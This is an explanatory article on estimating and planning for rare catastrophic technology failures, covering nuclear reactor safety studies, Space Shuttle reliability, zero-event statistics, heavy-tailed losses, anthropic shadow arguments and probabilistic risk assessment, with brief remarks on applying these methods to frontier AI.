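# Planning for rare catastrophic technology failures with little precedent

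## What makes a rare failure without precedent hard to plan for?

A low-probability, high-consequence failure is one that a technology's operators expect to see rarely or never in its working life, but that would do very great harm. The standard example is a nuclear reactor meltdown. Another is the loss of a crewed spacecraft, and many researchers now include a catastrophe caused by advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Planners handle most hazards by counting past accidents, but for these failures they have few or none to count. Engineers, forecasters and regulators have therefore had to rely on varying amounts of calculation, expert judgement and imagination.

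The United States Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, faced this problem in 1957. Congress was preparing a law on compensation for nuclear accidents and wanted to know how bad an accident could be. No reactor had yet had the kind of accident Congress was asking about. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes how Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that a sudden loss of coolant, together with the failure of the emergency cooling and the containment building, could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. The AEC polled experts on the odds and put them at around one in a million per reactor per year, but admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure.

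Congress's atomic energy committee asked for an update in 1964, but the new estimates did not help much. A contractor working from the thin operating record could conclude only that a major accident would happen at most once in 500 years of reactor operation, which would allow two a year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors. Another estimate, which combined judgement with failure data, ranged from one in 100 million to one in 10 quadrillion per year. The two results are consistent, since the contractor's figure is only an upper limit, but they differ by a factor of at least 200,000, and no regulator can license a reactor with that much uncertainty. The AEC's staff judged the estimates useless, and the commission left the update unpublished and fell back on the qualitative rules of conservative design and several layers of defence.

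### What "risk" means here

Most of the field uses a definition from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. A risk analysis, on their account, answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely that is, and what the consequences would be. Each line of the answer is a triplet of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*, and the risk is the whole list:

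R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Kaplan and Garrick object to the common shorthand that risk is probability times consequence. Suppose one hazard kills one person every year and another kills 10,000 people once in 10,000 years. Both average one death a year, but an ambulance service that can cope with the first would be little help with the second. Kaplan and Garrick instead list the possible scenarios in order of damage and add up their probabilities, starting from the worst. The resulting curve shows the chance of suffering at least a given level of damage. Low-probability, high-consequence failures appear at the far end of this curve, whereas an average makes them hard to see.

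Whether a probability is low depends on the period and the number of machines it covers, which is why the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) adds the time horizon as a fourth question. A probability of one in a million per reactor per year comes to about one in 25,000 over a reactor's forty-year life, and about one in 25 for 1,000 such reactors over the same period. Established industries state the unit in their limits. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites the American aviation rule that failures preventing continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. A single aeroplane would take about 114,000 years of non-stop flying to reach a billion hours. British nuclear regulators call a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per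 year unacceptable, and one below one in a million broadly acceptable.

"High consequence" has no comparable numerical threshold. For planning purposes, the harm is high when the first case would be too damaging to accept as a way to learn.

### Four conditions that go by the name of uncertainty

Planners may know a great deal about the *p* in the triplet or nothing whatever. Four conditions are worth keeping apart.

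Planners can estimate the odds of events with *known frequencies* from past records. A motor insurer cannot tell which of its customers will crash next year, but it has seen enough crashes to price its policies.

With *uncertain frequencies*, a rate exists, but the planner knows it only within a range. Someone buying a car model released last spring is in this position, because a few months of repair records can rule out very frequent gearbox failures but little else. Sunstein (2023), in *‘We simply do not know’*, gives the example of a risk of death between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 40,000, with 10 million people exposed. A regulator can work with the resulting range of 250 to 500 deaths.

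In *Knightian uncertainty*, the possible outcomes are known but their probabilities are not. The economist Frank Knight distinguished it from ordinary risk in 1921. A family buying a house beside an empty field can list what the council may put there, such as a park, a school or a bypass, but has no sound basis for assigning odds to each. Sunstein treats the distinction as a matter of degree. A probability known to lie between 1.99% and 2% is almost ordinary risk, while one that could be anything from 1% to 99% is close to pure Knightian uncertainty. He borrows an example from the philosopher Jon Elster. A political scientist could be persuaded to name a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but it is doubtful that anyone would act on it.

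*Deep ambiguity* means that nobody has thought of some of the possible outcomes. Kaplan and Garrick mention a man in Los Angeles whose enemies put a rattlesnake in his mailbox. If anyone had asked him beforehand whether reaching in for his mail was a risk, he would have said of course not, because the possibility of a snake had not occurred to him. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that deep ambiguity is worse than Knightian uncertainty, because probabilities have to be assigned to events and nobody can list all the events.

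Under the last two conditions, a regulator may be tempted to leave the disaster out of its comparison of costs and benefits, which has the same effect as counting the harm as zero. Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, warns that this omission can seriously skew the comparison.

### Chance and ignorance

The distinction between chance and lack of knowledge applies to all four conditions. Whether a drawing pin lands point up on the next throw is a matter of chance, but how often it does so in the long run is a fact about the pin that anyone can find out by throwing it a thousand times. Kaplan and Garrick call the rate in the world *frequency* and the measure of what somebody knows *probability*. Engineers call uncertainty that comes from not knowing *epistemic*, and in principle study can reduce it. Most of the uncertainty about a failure that has never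 happened is epistemic. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about advanced AI, partly because historical data are missing.

A rare failure without precedent is hard to plan for because there are no similar cases from which to estimate its probability. Events that are rare in any one place can sometimes be forecast by pooling cases from many places. *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (2022), a report on a National Academies workshop, gives an example from the engineer Alon Orlitsky, who described forecasting terrorist attacks city by city from a database of more than 50,000 events in some 12,000 cities. Attacks were rare in most of those cities, but the pooled data contained enough of them to make forecasts using a formula that Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised for breaking the Enigma code. The forecasts matched the next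 year's attacks well, even in cities that had had few or none the year before. There is no such pool of cases for a nuclear war next year, and Orlitsky thought predicting one was impossible. He pointed to the computer scientists Martin Hellman and Vinton Cerf, who had debated the probability in print and could agree only that it was too high.

Kaplan and Garrick argue that planners should still use numbers for one-off disasters, because when frequencies are missing, probability as a measure of belief is the only tool left. Knight, and John Maynard Keynes after him, thought that for some questions no such number had any basis. They disagree partly about what "probability" means. The AEC's one-in-a-million figure fairly represented what the experts it polled believed, which is all that Kaplan and Garrick require of a probability. But Congress needed to know how often reactors would melt, and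 the figure could not establish that.

Kaplan and Garrick recognized that deep ambiguity is harder for their scheme to handle. Critics of a large reactor study of the 1970s had complained that any list of scenarios is finite and that the danger lies in what is missing from it. Kaplan and Garrick replied by adding a category called "other" for everything nobody has thought of. It gets a probability like the rest, and the analyst always has at least one piece of evidence for setting it, namely that nothing in the category has happened yet. This at least makes the analyst acknowledge the gap, but it is unclear how much damage to assign to the category. A planner can hold money or staff in reserve for "other" and add a general barrier such as a containment building, but cannot design a specific safeguard.

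### Why a wrong estimate can survive for decades

A planner who underestimates the chance of a reactor accident will probably never find out, whereas a badly calibrated weather forecaster finds out within weeks. Suppose the true chance of a disaster at a plant is one in 1,000 per year, and the planner puts it at one in a million. The plant still has a 96% chance of operating for forty years without a disaster. About ninety-six of every hundred planners who make this thousandfold error will therefore retire with a clean record and, very likely, a reputation for sound judgement. A regulator watching a hundred such plants would learn faster, but only from disasters.

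In 1955 McCullough, Mills and Teller, who advised the AEC, described reactors as "deceptively safe" in *The safety of Nuclear Reactors*. They wrote that no runaway reactor had yet killed anyone, but that nobody could count on such luck to last indefinitely. They wanted operators to be as cautious after ten years of safe operation as on the day a reactor first started.

Precautions against a rare failure are hard to justify because they cost money every year and their benefit is hard to see. A nuclear plant's owner has to pay for a containment building, spare pumps, inspectors and licensing delays. If no accident follows, it is hard to tell whether the precautions worked or were never needed. By 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr was complaining that excessive caution had produced a generation of "nuclear hypochondriacs". Numerical targets did not settle such arguments. Wellock notes that the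 Atomic Energy Commission's staff informally set a goal of one in 10 million for any single accident scenario, but that confirming a plant met it would have taken generations of operation.

Overestimates of a danger can also go uncorrected, because no event shows planners that the danger they spent heavily to prevent was never real. Sunstein remarks that nuclear power and genetically modified crops, once favourite examples of looming worst cases, now look badly dated in that role. But excessive precaution shows up in every budget, where somebody has a reason to challenge it, while too little precaution looks like thrift until an accident happens.

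### Where the underestimate gets in

Planners can underestimate a rare failure by not imagining it, by giving it too low a probability, or by giving it a fair probability and still not acting on it. In the 1960s, American reactor safety planners made, or nearly made, all three mistakes.

Nuclear experts were slow to see how a reactor accident could breach the containment building. The 1957 study had assumed that the containment failed along with the cooling, but only as a hypothetical worst case. Experts did not recognise until 1966, during the review of two large new plants, that a melting core might have enough energy to go through the reactor vessel and then the containment, so that one cause could defeat two barriers that had looked separate on paper. They called this the China syndrome, after a joke about where the molten core would end up. Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National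 Laboratory, later said that until then everyone had counted on the containment to hold in every case.

Experts disagreed widely about how likely a nuclear reactor was to fail to shut down in an emergency. Reactors have a system that stops the chain reaction when something goes wrong, such as a loss of the water supply, and by 1969 engineers knew it might fail. General Electric, a reactor manufacturer, estimated the odds of such an accident at less than one in 400 trillion. Stephen Hanauer, an adviser to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), called that figure "nonsense". The AEC's staff estimated the unreliability of shutdown systems at about one in 1,000, and experts in three countries gave estimates between one in 100 and one in 10,000. A manufacturing defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a reactor in West Germany.

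Even with those much higher estimates available, the question of what to do about failed shutdowns stayed unresolved for another fifteen years. The delay was only partly a failure to act on what was known, since all four reactor manufacturers kept denying that the accident was credible. Real cases usually involve more than one weakness, but it is still useful to distinguish them because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. More careful arithmetic cannot account for a scenario that nobody has written down, and a more vivid scenario does not help when a board has already accepted the estimate and put off acting on it.

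All three difficulties apply to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These systems learn patterns from very large amounts of data and can then do many kinds of task, from writing software to advising on chemistry. Developers replace them every few months, so the operating record comes largely from models that are already being phased out. Carpenter and colleagues contrast frontier models with new medicines. Doctors may not know how often a new medicine will harm the liver, but they know what liver damage is, how to test for it and what it costs. For a frontier model nobody can list the harms in advance, because users find new applications and a capable model may reach a goal in a way its developers never considered. Collections of past AI incidents are of limited help. Ziosi and colleagues point out that many rely on voluntary reports, which favour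 events that drew publicity over the most likely or most severe ones, and that published catalogues of AI risks can give a misleading sense of completeness. Developers mostly base their limits on what a model can do, rather than on a probability of harm like the one in the aviation rule.

Normalcy bias, the tendency to expect things to go on as usual and to read warnings in the least alarming way, also makes planning harder. Keynes described something similar when he wrote that we treat the present as a better guide to the future than past experience justifies. Planners have three main countermeasures. Scenario analysis tests plans against several detailed accounts of how the future could go; one proposal, "dark speculation", would have insurers price the invented disasters. In a rehearsal, the people who would have to respond to a failure practice their response and find out what they lack.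 Red teaming assigns people to attack a plan, an argument or a system so that its owners find the weaknesses first, though the attackers, too, can only try what they think of.

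## What does a record without a disaster prove?

For many rare failures, the only direct evidence is a run of trials in which nothing went wrong. The Space Shuttle flew 24 times without losing a crew before *Challenger* broke up in 1986. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official accident report, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's managers put the chance of a loss at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers, who had the same flight record to go on, put it nearer 1 in 100.

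### The rule of three

Assume that every flight has the same chance *p* of disaster and that flights do not affect one another. The chance of *n* safe flights in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A statistician who wants an upper bound on p raises it until a clean run of that length would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of (1 − p) is close to −p. Taking logarithms of both sides therefore gives −np ≈ −3, or

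p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who reported no deaths in more than 30 operations. For 24 Shuttle flights, the rule gives 12.5%, and the exact solution is 11.7%. Even a Shuttle that crashed on average once in nine flights would have had about a 6% chance of completing its first 24 without a crash.

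By the same formula, NASA would have had to fly about 300,000 times without a loss to bring the bound down to the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000. At one launch a day, that would take more than 800 years.

The 24 flights did little to show whether the managers or the engineers were right. The chance of 24 safe flights was almost 100% if the managers were right and 79% if the engineers were. Someone who initially thought the two estimates equally likely should have been only 56% confident in the managers' estimate after those flights.

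If p were at the bound of 3/n, the next n flights would bring three disasters on average. A clean record is therefore little reassurance to a planner who intends to make another n flights, and even less to one who intends to make ten times as many.

### From a bound to an estimate

A planner comparing costs usually needs a best estimate of p as well as an upper bound. The raw frequency, zero out of 24, is too low. Bayesian statisticians start instead from a *prior*, which describes how likely they thought each possible value of p was before the trials, and update it using the results.

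In the eighteenth century, Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed treating every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely at the start. After n trials without a failure, his estimate is 1/(n + 2), which for the Shuttle is 1 in 26, or 3.8%. Another common choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives more weight to values near 0 and near 1. Its estimate is 0.5/(n + 1), or 2% for the Shuttle. Laplace's estimate is nearly double the Jeffreys estimate, although statisticians use both priors to express ignorance.

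The reason is easiest to see if the prior is written as an imaginary earlier record, with *a* failures in *m* trials. The new estimate simply pools the imaginary record with the real one:

estimate = (a + real failures) / (m + real trials)

With no real failures, the numerator is just *a*, which comes entirely from the prior, however many safe flights there have been. The table applies the formula to the Shuttle after its 24 safe flights and again after the loss of the twenty-fifth.

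| Starting belief | Imaginary record | After 24 safe flights | After the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 1 failure in 2 | 3.8% | 7.4% |
| Jeffreys | 0.5 in 1 | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| Engineers' figure | 1 in 100 | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Managers' figure | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001% | 0.002% |

On the last line, even the loss of a Shuttle raises the estimate only to 1 in 50,000, because the imaginary record is so long. If a manager had instead based the same estimate of 1 in 100,000 on just 100 imaginary flights with a thousandth of a failure among them, the accident would have raised it to 0.8%. So anyone who offers a very small probability should also say how much evidence it is based on.

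Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue that planners should put what they know into the prior instead of pretending to know nothing. Their example is a new contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give patients before a scan. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and none of the first 167 patients given the new one had such a reaction. By the rule of three, the new agent's risk could still be as high as 1.8%, twelve times the old one's. Winkler and colleagues start from the old rate, assume a 95% chance that the new agent is less than five times as risky, and estimate its risk at 0.02%, with an upper limit of 0.11%.

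Their ceiling is more believable than 1.8%, but the estimate looks too low. If the new agent were exactly as risky as the old one, there would still be a 78% chance that none of the 167 patients had a reaction, so the trial is weak evidence of any improvement. Yet the estimate drops to about a seventh of the old risk, mostly because of the prior's shape, which concentrates probability near zero.

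Their warning against using cautious figures as inputs to a longer calculation is better supported. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three ceiling as the false-alarm rate gave her just under a 2% chance of having the disorder, while using the best estimate of that rate gave about 5%. Overstating the false-alarm rate made real illness look less likely. A plant operator who overstates how often a warning light gives false alarms will likewise be too ready to ignore it.

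Safety engineers have many other formulas. Freeman (2011) had already collected twelve statistical tools for estimating the frequency of an event that has never occurred, and he added another in *What to Do When Nothing Has Happened?*. Stratigery's *What To Do When Nothing Has Happened*, a blog summary of his survey, lists 1/(3n) and 1.3863/(2n) among his recommendations for records of ten years or more, where n is the length of the run without an event. For a run of 24, they give 1.4% and 2.9%. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, propose 2/(5n), which gives 1.7%. They object to the rule of three partly because its pessimism compounds when an analyst combines several such bounds.

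The choice among these formulas matters less than it may seem. Each is roughly a constant divided by n, and the constants range from 1/3 to 3. Even with the most generous formula, it would take about 33,000 safe flights to get a figure as low as 1 in 100,000.

### Borrowing a record from similar machines

Planners who cannot wait for 33,000 flights can take a base rate for the new machine from the records of other machines. The group of past cases they choose is called a *reference class*. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, did this for the Shuttle's solid-fuel boosters. He reviewed all earlier flights of such rockets and found 121 failures in nearly 2,900, or about 1 in 25.

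The larger record gives a much narrower range. Chance alone is very unlikely to have moved Ullian's figure outside 3.4% to 5%, whereas the Shuttle's own flights were consistent with any failure rate from zero to 12%. But his figure describes solid rockets in general, and the Shuttle's boosters might have been more or less reliable than most.

Many of the 121 failures happened on the first few flights of a new design, before engineers had found its mistakes, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer rate for a mature rocket. He thought careful selection of parts and careful inspection might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but doubted that the technology of the time could reach 1 in 1,000. Since the Shuttle had two boosters, he doubled these rates, which turned a mature rocket's 1 in 50 into 1 in 25 per flight. A Shuttle with that failure rate had a 38% chance of flying safely 24 times, so its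 clean record was consistent with the base rate.

NASA officials rejected the comparison because Ullian's rockets had carried no crew. They argued that the probability of success for a crewed vehicle was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. He also noticed that the officials refused to use the history of rockets but appealed to the history of crewed flight in the same passage.

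The officials were partly right, because people do inspect a crewed vehicle more carefully, and a fair base rate should be lowered to reflect that, as Feynman lowered his. But lowering the estimate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 assumes that this care makes a rocket a thousand times safer, and the officials had only 24 flights to show it.

This kind of dispute is hard to avoid because every case belongs to many classes. A Shuttle booster is a rocket, a solid rocket, a mature solid rocket and a part of a crewed vehicle. A narrower class has fewer members that are more alike, and there is no formula for choosing the right width. It is sensible to try several classes and see whether the decision changes. The decision hardly changed for the boosters, because every class Feynman considered gave a risk hundreds of times the managers' figure or more. The classes that forecasters propose for advanced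 AI lead to much wider disagreement.

### When the trials are not alike

All these calculations assume that every trial carries the same risk, which was not true of the Shuttle's main engines. They had about 16 serious failures in about 250,000 seconds of running, 13 in the first half of that time and three in the second. The full record implies a serious failure about once in 31 missions for each engine, while the second half alone implies one in 83. Engineers had been finding and fixing faults, so the older record overstated the danger. Feynman still expected at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds, a rate of 1 in 500 per engine per mission, not counting the faults that engineers knew about but had not solved.

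Changes can also make a good record overstate how safe a technology is. *Challenger* and the flights before it ran their engines at 104% of rated power for most of the ascent, and NASA planned to go to 109% for heavier loads. Engineers supposed, from data on the material, that turbine blades would crack about twice as fast at 109%. If so, two seconds of safe running at 104% counted as only one second at 109%. Feynman added that nobody had studied how uncertain this conversion was.

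At the National Academies workshop on rare events, one participant, Barrett, concluded that analysts have to keep repeating their calculations because the systems keep evolving. This is a problem for AI developers. Suppose a model has handled a million conversations without a serious accident. The rule of three puts the risk below 3 in a million per conversation, as long as future conversations are like the past ones. Then the developer releases a more capable successor, and users start trusting it with longer and more important tasks. If a disaster requires some ability that the old model lacked, none of the million conversations tested for it, so n is zero for that failure and the rule of three gives no bound on its risk.

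Some of the evidence from an old model may carry over to a new one, for example if both have the same safeguards. But a rocket engineer could at least guess at a factor of two between two power settings, and no comparable factor is obvious for two AI models. Even for a single model, a million conversations may amount to far fewer independent trials. Every copy has the same flaws, and if only a particular kind of request triggers one of them, a million conversations without that kind of request provide no evidence about it.

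### When a few disasters do most of the harm

A record with many accidents can still mislead if the accidents differ greatly in size. Imagine an industry in which 999 of every 1,000 accidents kill one person and the other kills 100,000. The true average is about 101 deaths per accident. A planner with a record of 100 accidents has a 90% chance of finding none that killed 100,000, and will then calculate an average of one death. The other 10% of planners will calculate an average of 1,000 or more, which is far too high. These errors cancel out over many records, but a planner usually has only one, and it probably understates the average.

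Losses of this sort have a *heavy tail*, meaning that very large events are rare, but much less rare than they would be if sizes clustered around an average as people's heights do. A common description is the power law, in which the frequency of events of size x is proportional to x^(−α). With α at 2.4, events of at least ten times a given size are about 25 times rarer than events of at least that size. With α at 2 or below, the average of the fitted curve is infinite, and in practice the average of a growing record keeps rising as larger events occur.

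Statisticians deal with this by *tail fitting*. They fit a curve to only the larger events and extend it to sizes that the record barely contains. Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events*, used this method to test whether the attacks of 11 September 2001 were an outlier. Their database listed 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007. They removed the attack on New York, listed at 2,749 deaths, so that it would not influence the answer. The largest remaining attack, a set of truck bombings in Sinjar, Iraq, killed about 500 people.

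They then fitted a power law to the attacks that had killed at least ten people. To account for chance variation in the record, they created 10,000 artificial records by drawing attacks at random from the real one, with repeats allowed, and refitted the curve to each. The average chance that any one attack would be at least as large as the New York attack was 0.000027. Over 13,274 attacks, that gives 0.36 expected events of that size, or about a 30% chance of at least one.

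The estimate depends on the curve and its cut-off. When Clauset and Woodard also let the cut-off of ten deaths vary, the chance rose to 35%, with a 90% range from 18% to 67%. Two other curves, the stretched exponential and the log-normal, gave 19% and 11%. They could not tell from the data which of the three curves was right, so they reported a range of 11% to 35%. Even at 11%, an attack of that size was not a remote possibility, although nothing else in the record had come near it.

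Estimating the chance of a large disaster from small ones assumes that the same process produces both, and at a steady rate. The first assumption held up fairly well for terrorism. Deadly attacks rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, yet the share that killed ten or more stayed at about 8%. The rate was clearly not steady, and Clauset and Woodard made separate forecasts for 2012 to 2021 based on different numbers of attacks. At the 2007 level of violence, the chance of another attack the size of 9/11 was 19% to 46%. With a fifth as many attacks, it was 4% to 12%.

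Tail fitting, which extends a curve through small accidents to estimate the probability of large ones, is less useful to a reactor planner. It needs hundreds of smaller accidents of the same kind, and a meltdown that breaches the containment may come about in a different way from a leaking valve. If so, the curve can't be used to estimate the probability of such a meltdown.

### Disasters that would have left no observers

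Some disasters could be missing from the record because nobody would have survived to record them. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that estimates based on history are therefore too low for anything that might have wiped out humanity or its ancestors. Suppose the chance of a supervolcanic eruption in a million years is 50%, and humans have a 10% chance of surviving one. Of 1,000 such planets, 500 would have no eruption, 50 would have one that humans survive, and 450 would have one that kills everyone. People would remain on 550 planets, and only 50 of those, or 9%, would have an eruption in their past, while the true chance is 5.5 times as high.

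This factor is larger for deadlier disasters. Ćirković and colleagues would place no confidence in an estimate from history for a disaster that kills everybody. They apply the argument to asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and nearby exploding stars, and note that telescope searches now reveal more about the danger from asteroids than old craters do.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic about the planets but denies that it makes history misleading. The people on a surviving planet are trying to infer the eruption rate, and their survival is itself evidence that the rate is low. He argues that this effect and the anthropic shadow cancel out.

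The cancellation can be seen in the example of a planet that has survived eleven periods with one eruption, where the eruption rate is either 50% per period or 1 in 11. Surviving all eleven periods is about 280 times as likely at the lower rate. Among planets that survive, a record with just one eruption is about four times as likely at the higher rate, which is the shadow. Together, the two effects favour the lower rate by about 72 to 1. The ratio is the same for a coin that has landed heads once in eleven throws, where nobody's survival is at stake.

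If each eruption leaves a chance Q of survival, k eruptions multiply the probability of the whole history by Q^k. That factor doesn't depend on the eruption rate, so it cancels out of any comparison between rates. Ćirković and colleagues' own formula for a series of disasters has the same structure.

The main question is whether people can count their own survival as evidence of safety, given that they could not have observed anything else. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, tests this with a hypothetical game. A player picks at random between two guns, one that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000, pulls the trigger on themselves and survives. They must then play a second round, with either the same gun or the other one. Players who always keep the gun have about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, while those who always switch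 have about a 1 in 1,000 chance. Choosing to keep the gun means treating survival as evidence that it is the safer one. The post finds that being unable to observe one's own extinction distorts the evidence, an effect called the anthropic shadow, only under the very particular assumption that there are very many inhabited planets and people reason as though they were drawn at random from observers at the same point in their planet's history.

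Thomas expects disagreement to continue over how people should reason about who and where they are. His objection still seems stronger, because defenders of the anthropic shadow have to explain why survival should not count as evidence that the risk is low.

Most technological disasters, such as a lost Shuttle or a melted reactor, leave plenty of witnesses. A technology that might kill everyone could leave none, which could bias its record, but the shortness of the record is the larger problem. *Homo sapiens* has lasted about 200,000 years. If all those years count as evidence, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 in 67,000 per year on the chance of extinction from natural causes. Nuclear weapons have existed for only about 80 years, so the same rule gives an upper bound of a little under 4% per year on the chance that they will cause human extinction.

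## How do engineers calculate the odds of an accident that has not happened?

*Probabilistic risk assessment* (PRA) calculates the probability of an accident by combining the probabilities of the smaller failures that would have to happen first. A reactor meltdown may have no precedent, but engineers can estimate how often pumps, valves and switches fail because plants test and repair them regularly. Early attempts at this kind of calculation failed. In 1953 the statistics director at Hanford, where reactors made plutonium for American weapons, proposed calculating the probability of a disaster from the probability of each step leading to it. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400*, recounts that General Electric, which ran the site, gave up within eight months, partly because its statisticians did not know the reactors and its engineers did not know statistics.

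Engineers also lacked a common way to diagram chains of failures until 1962, when, according to Wellock, Bell Labs devised the fault tree for the American ballistic missile programme.

### From a stopped pump to a damaged core

An analyst wants to know a hypothetical plant's *core damage frequency*, the expected number of accidents that damage the reactor's fuel, per reactor per year. The plant's main cooling pump stops about once in ten years. Either of its two backup pumps can cool the reactor alone. If both fail, the operators can still connect a fire hose, but one time in ten they will not do so soon enough.

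The analyst begins with an *initiating event*, a disturbance of normal running, which here is the stopping of the main pump. From there the analyst draws an *event tree* forward in time, with a fork at each safeguard for whether it works. If P is the chance that both backup pumps fail, the tree has three paths:

| Backup pumps | Fire hose | Outcome | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one works | Not needed | Core safe | 0.1 × (1 − P) |
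| Both fail | Connected in time | Core safe | 0.1 × P × 0.9 |
| Both fail | Too late | Core damaged | 0.1 × P × 0.1 |

To find P, the analyst draws a *fault tree*, which starts from a failure and works backwards to its causes. An *OR gate* joins causes that can each produce the failure alone. A backup pump fails if its motor does not start (4 times in 10,000), if its valve sticks (5 in 10,000) or if somebody left it switched off after maintenance (1 in 10,000). Because these causes are rare, their probabilities can be added, so each pump fails about once in 1,000 demands.

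An *AND gate* joins failures that must all happen together. The plant loses its backup cooling only if both pumps fail, and if the failures are independent their probabilities multiply:

P = 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

That is one in a million, which gives the last path in the table a frequency of one in 100 million per year. In a real PRA, analysts do the same for pipe breaks, power cuts, fires and many other initiating events, then add up the frequencies of every path that ends in core damage. A frequency of one in 100 million per year is too low to observe at any plant, but analysts can calculate it from events that happen often enough to count.

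### When one cause disables both pumps

Multiplying the two pumps' failure probabilities is correct only if one pump's failure doesn't make the other's more likely. Bartel gives the example of two pumps that fail because someone maintained both incorrectly. Engineers call it a *common-cause failure* when one cause disables several safeguards that the analyst had counted as independent.

Suppose that 5% of each pump's failures come from a cause that also disables the other pump. The chance of losing both is then the shared part plus the independent part:

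P = (0.05 × 0.001) + (0.00095 × 0.00095) ≈ 0.00005

The risk is then about 5 in 100,000, roughly fifty times the first answer, although each pump is as reliable as before. Almost all of it comes from the shared cause. A third identical pump would cut the risk by a factor of 1,000 if all failures were independent, but by only about 2% if the shared cause disables that pump too.

A fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama in March 1975 showed that a single cause can damage many parts of a plant at once. The fire burned for seven hours and damaged more than 1,600 electrical cables, 628 of them important to safety. The operators could no longer monitor the plant normally and had to make emergency repairs to shut the reactor down safely.

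### Carrying the uncertainty through

Analysts seldom know the inputs exactly, so they give each one a range. A computer draws a value from each range, runs the calculation, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the answers shows how uncertain the result is. If the proportion of pump failures with a shared cause could be anywhere from 1% to 20%, the chance of losing both pumps ranges from about 1 in 90,000 to 1 in 5,000.

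Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, explain how to read such a spread using a plant whose core damage frequency has a 90% chance of lying between one in a million and one in 10,000 per year. The middle value is one in 100,000, but the mean is nearly three times as high because it includes the small chance that the frequency is much higher. Partly for this reason, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the regulation of American reactors from the AEC in 1975, compares the mean with its guidelines.

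### The Reactor Safety Study

The first full probabilistic risk assessment of a nuclear plant grew out of political pressure on the Atomic Energy Commission. In 1970 Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska asked to see an accident study that the commission had left unpublished in the 1960s. The commission refused but promised a new one. The Environmental Protection Agency was also pressing it to justify leaving the worst accidents out of its environmental statements, and the commission's general manager hoped that a study that included probabilities would overshadow the frightening estimates from 1957.

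In March 1972 Stephen Hanauer, the AEC adviser who had called General Electric's shutdown figure nonsense, met Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineering professor at MIT, to plan the study. Hanauer wrote, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Rasmussen warned him that the result would lack precision.

The commissioners hesitated for a year over whether to approve the study. James Ramey, the most influential of them, said he was against it if it showed even one death. The commissioners approved it in May 1973, after Rasmussen gave them a rough estimate of one in a million for the odds of a core melt with serious health effects. He had done little fault-tree work by then, and Wellock calls the estimate "more judgment than method".

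Nearly 60 people worked on the *Reactor Safety Study*, usually called WASH-1400. Its draft, published in August 1974, put the odds of an accident at one in 17,000, compared with the earlier estimate of one in a million. The study also found that most accidents would do less harm than people had feared. The risk came mainly from small leaks, human error and failures with a common cause, whereas regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe.

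Small leaks matter partly because the reactor loses water while its pressure stays high. When a large pipe breaks, the pressure collapses, and automatic pumps can pour in water at low pressure. A small leak requires different pumps, and more depends on what the operators do.

The final report of October 1975 opened with an executive summary that compared the risks of reactors with those of air crashes, hurricanes and other hazards. The AEC's chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, had already told Congress that a major accident was about as likely as drawing four of a kind at poker twice. The odds of air crashes and poker hands are well known, but Rasmussen's team had studied only two reactors in detail and extended the results to a hundred.

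### What the Lewis committee praised and condemned

After complaints from Congress, the NRC appointed seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis, including past critics and past defenders of the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U. S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. Event trees and fault trees had shown which accidents deserved attention. For example, the largest contributor to the risk of a core melt in one of the two reactors was a problem with a check valve, which the plants concerned had dealt with by 1978.

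The committee also defended using expert judgement where no data existed. It pointed out that betting odds at a racecourse are only opinions, yet over many races they match the results remarkably well. It was more worried about judgements on events nobody had experienced, such as the bursting of a reactor's pressure vessel.

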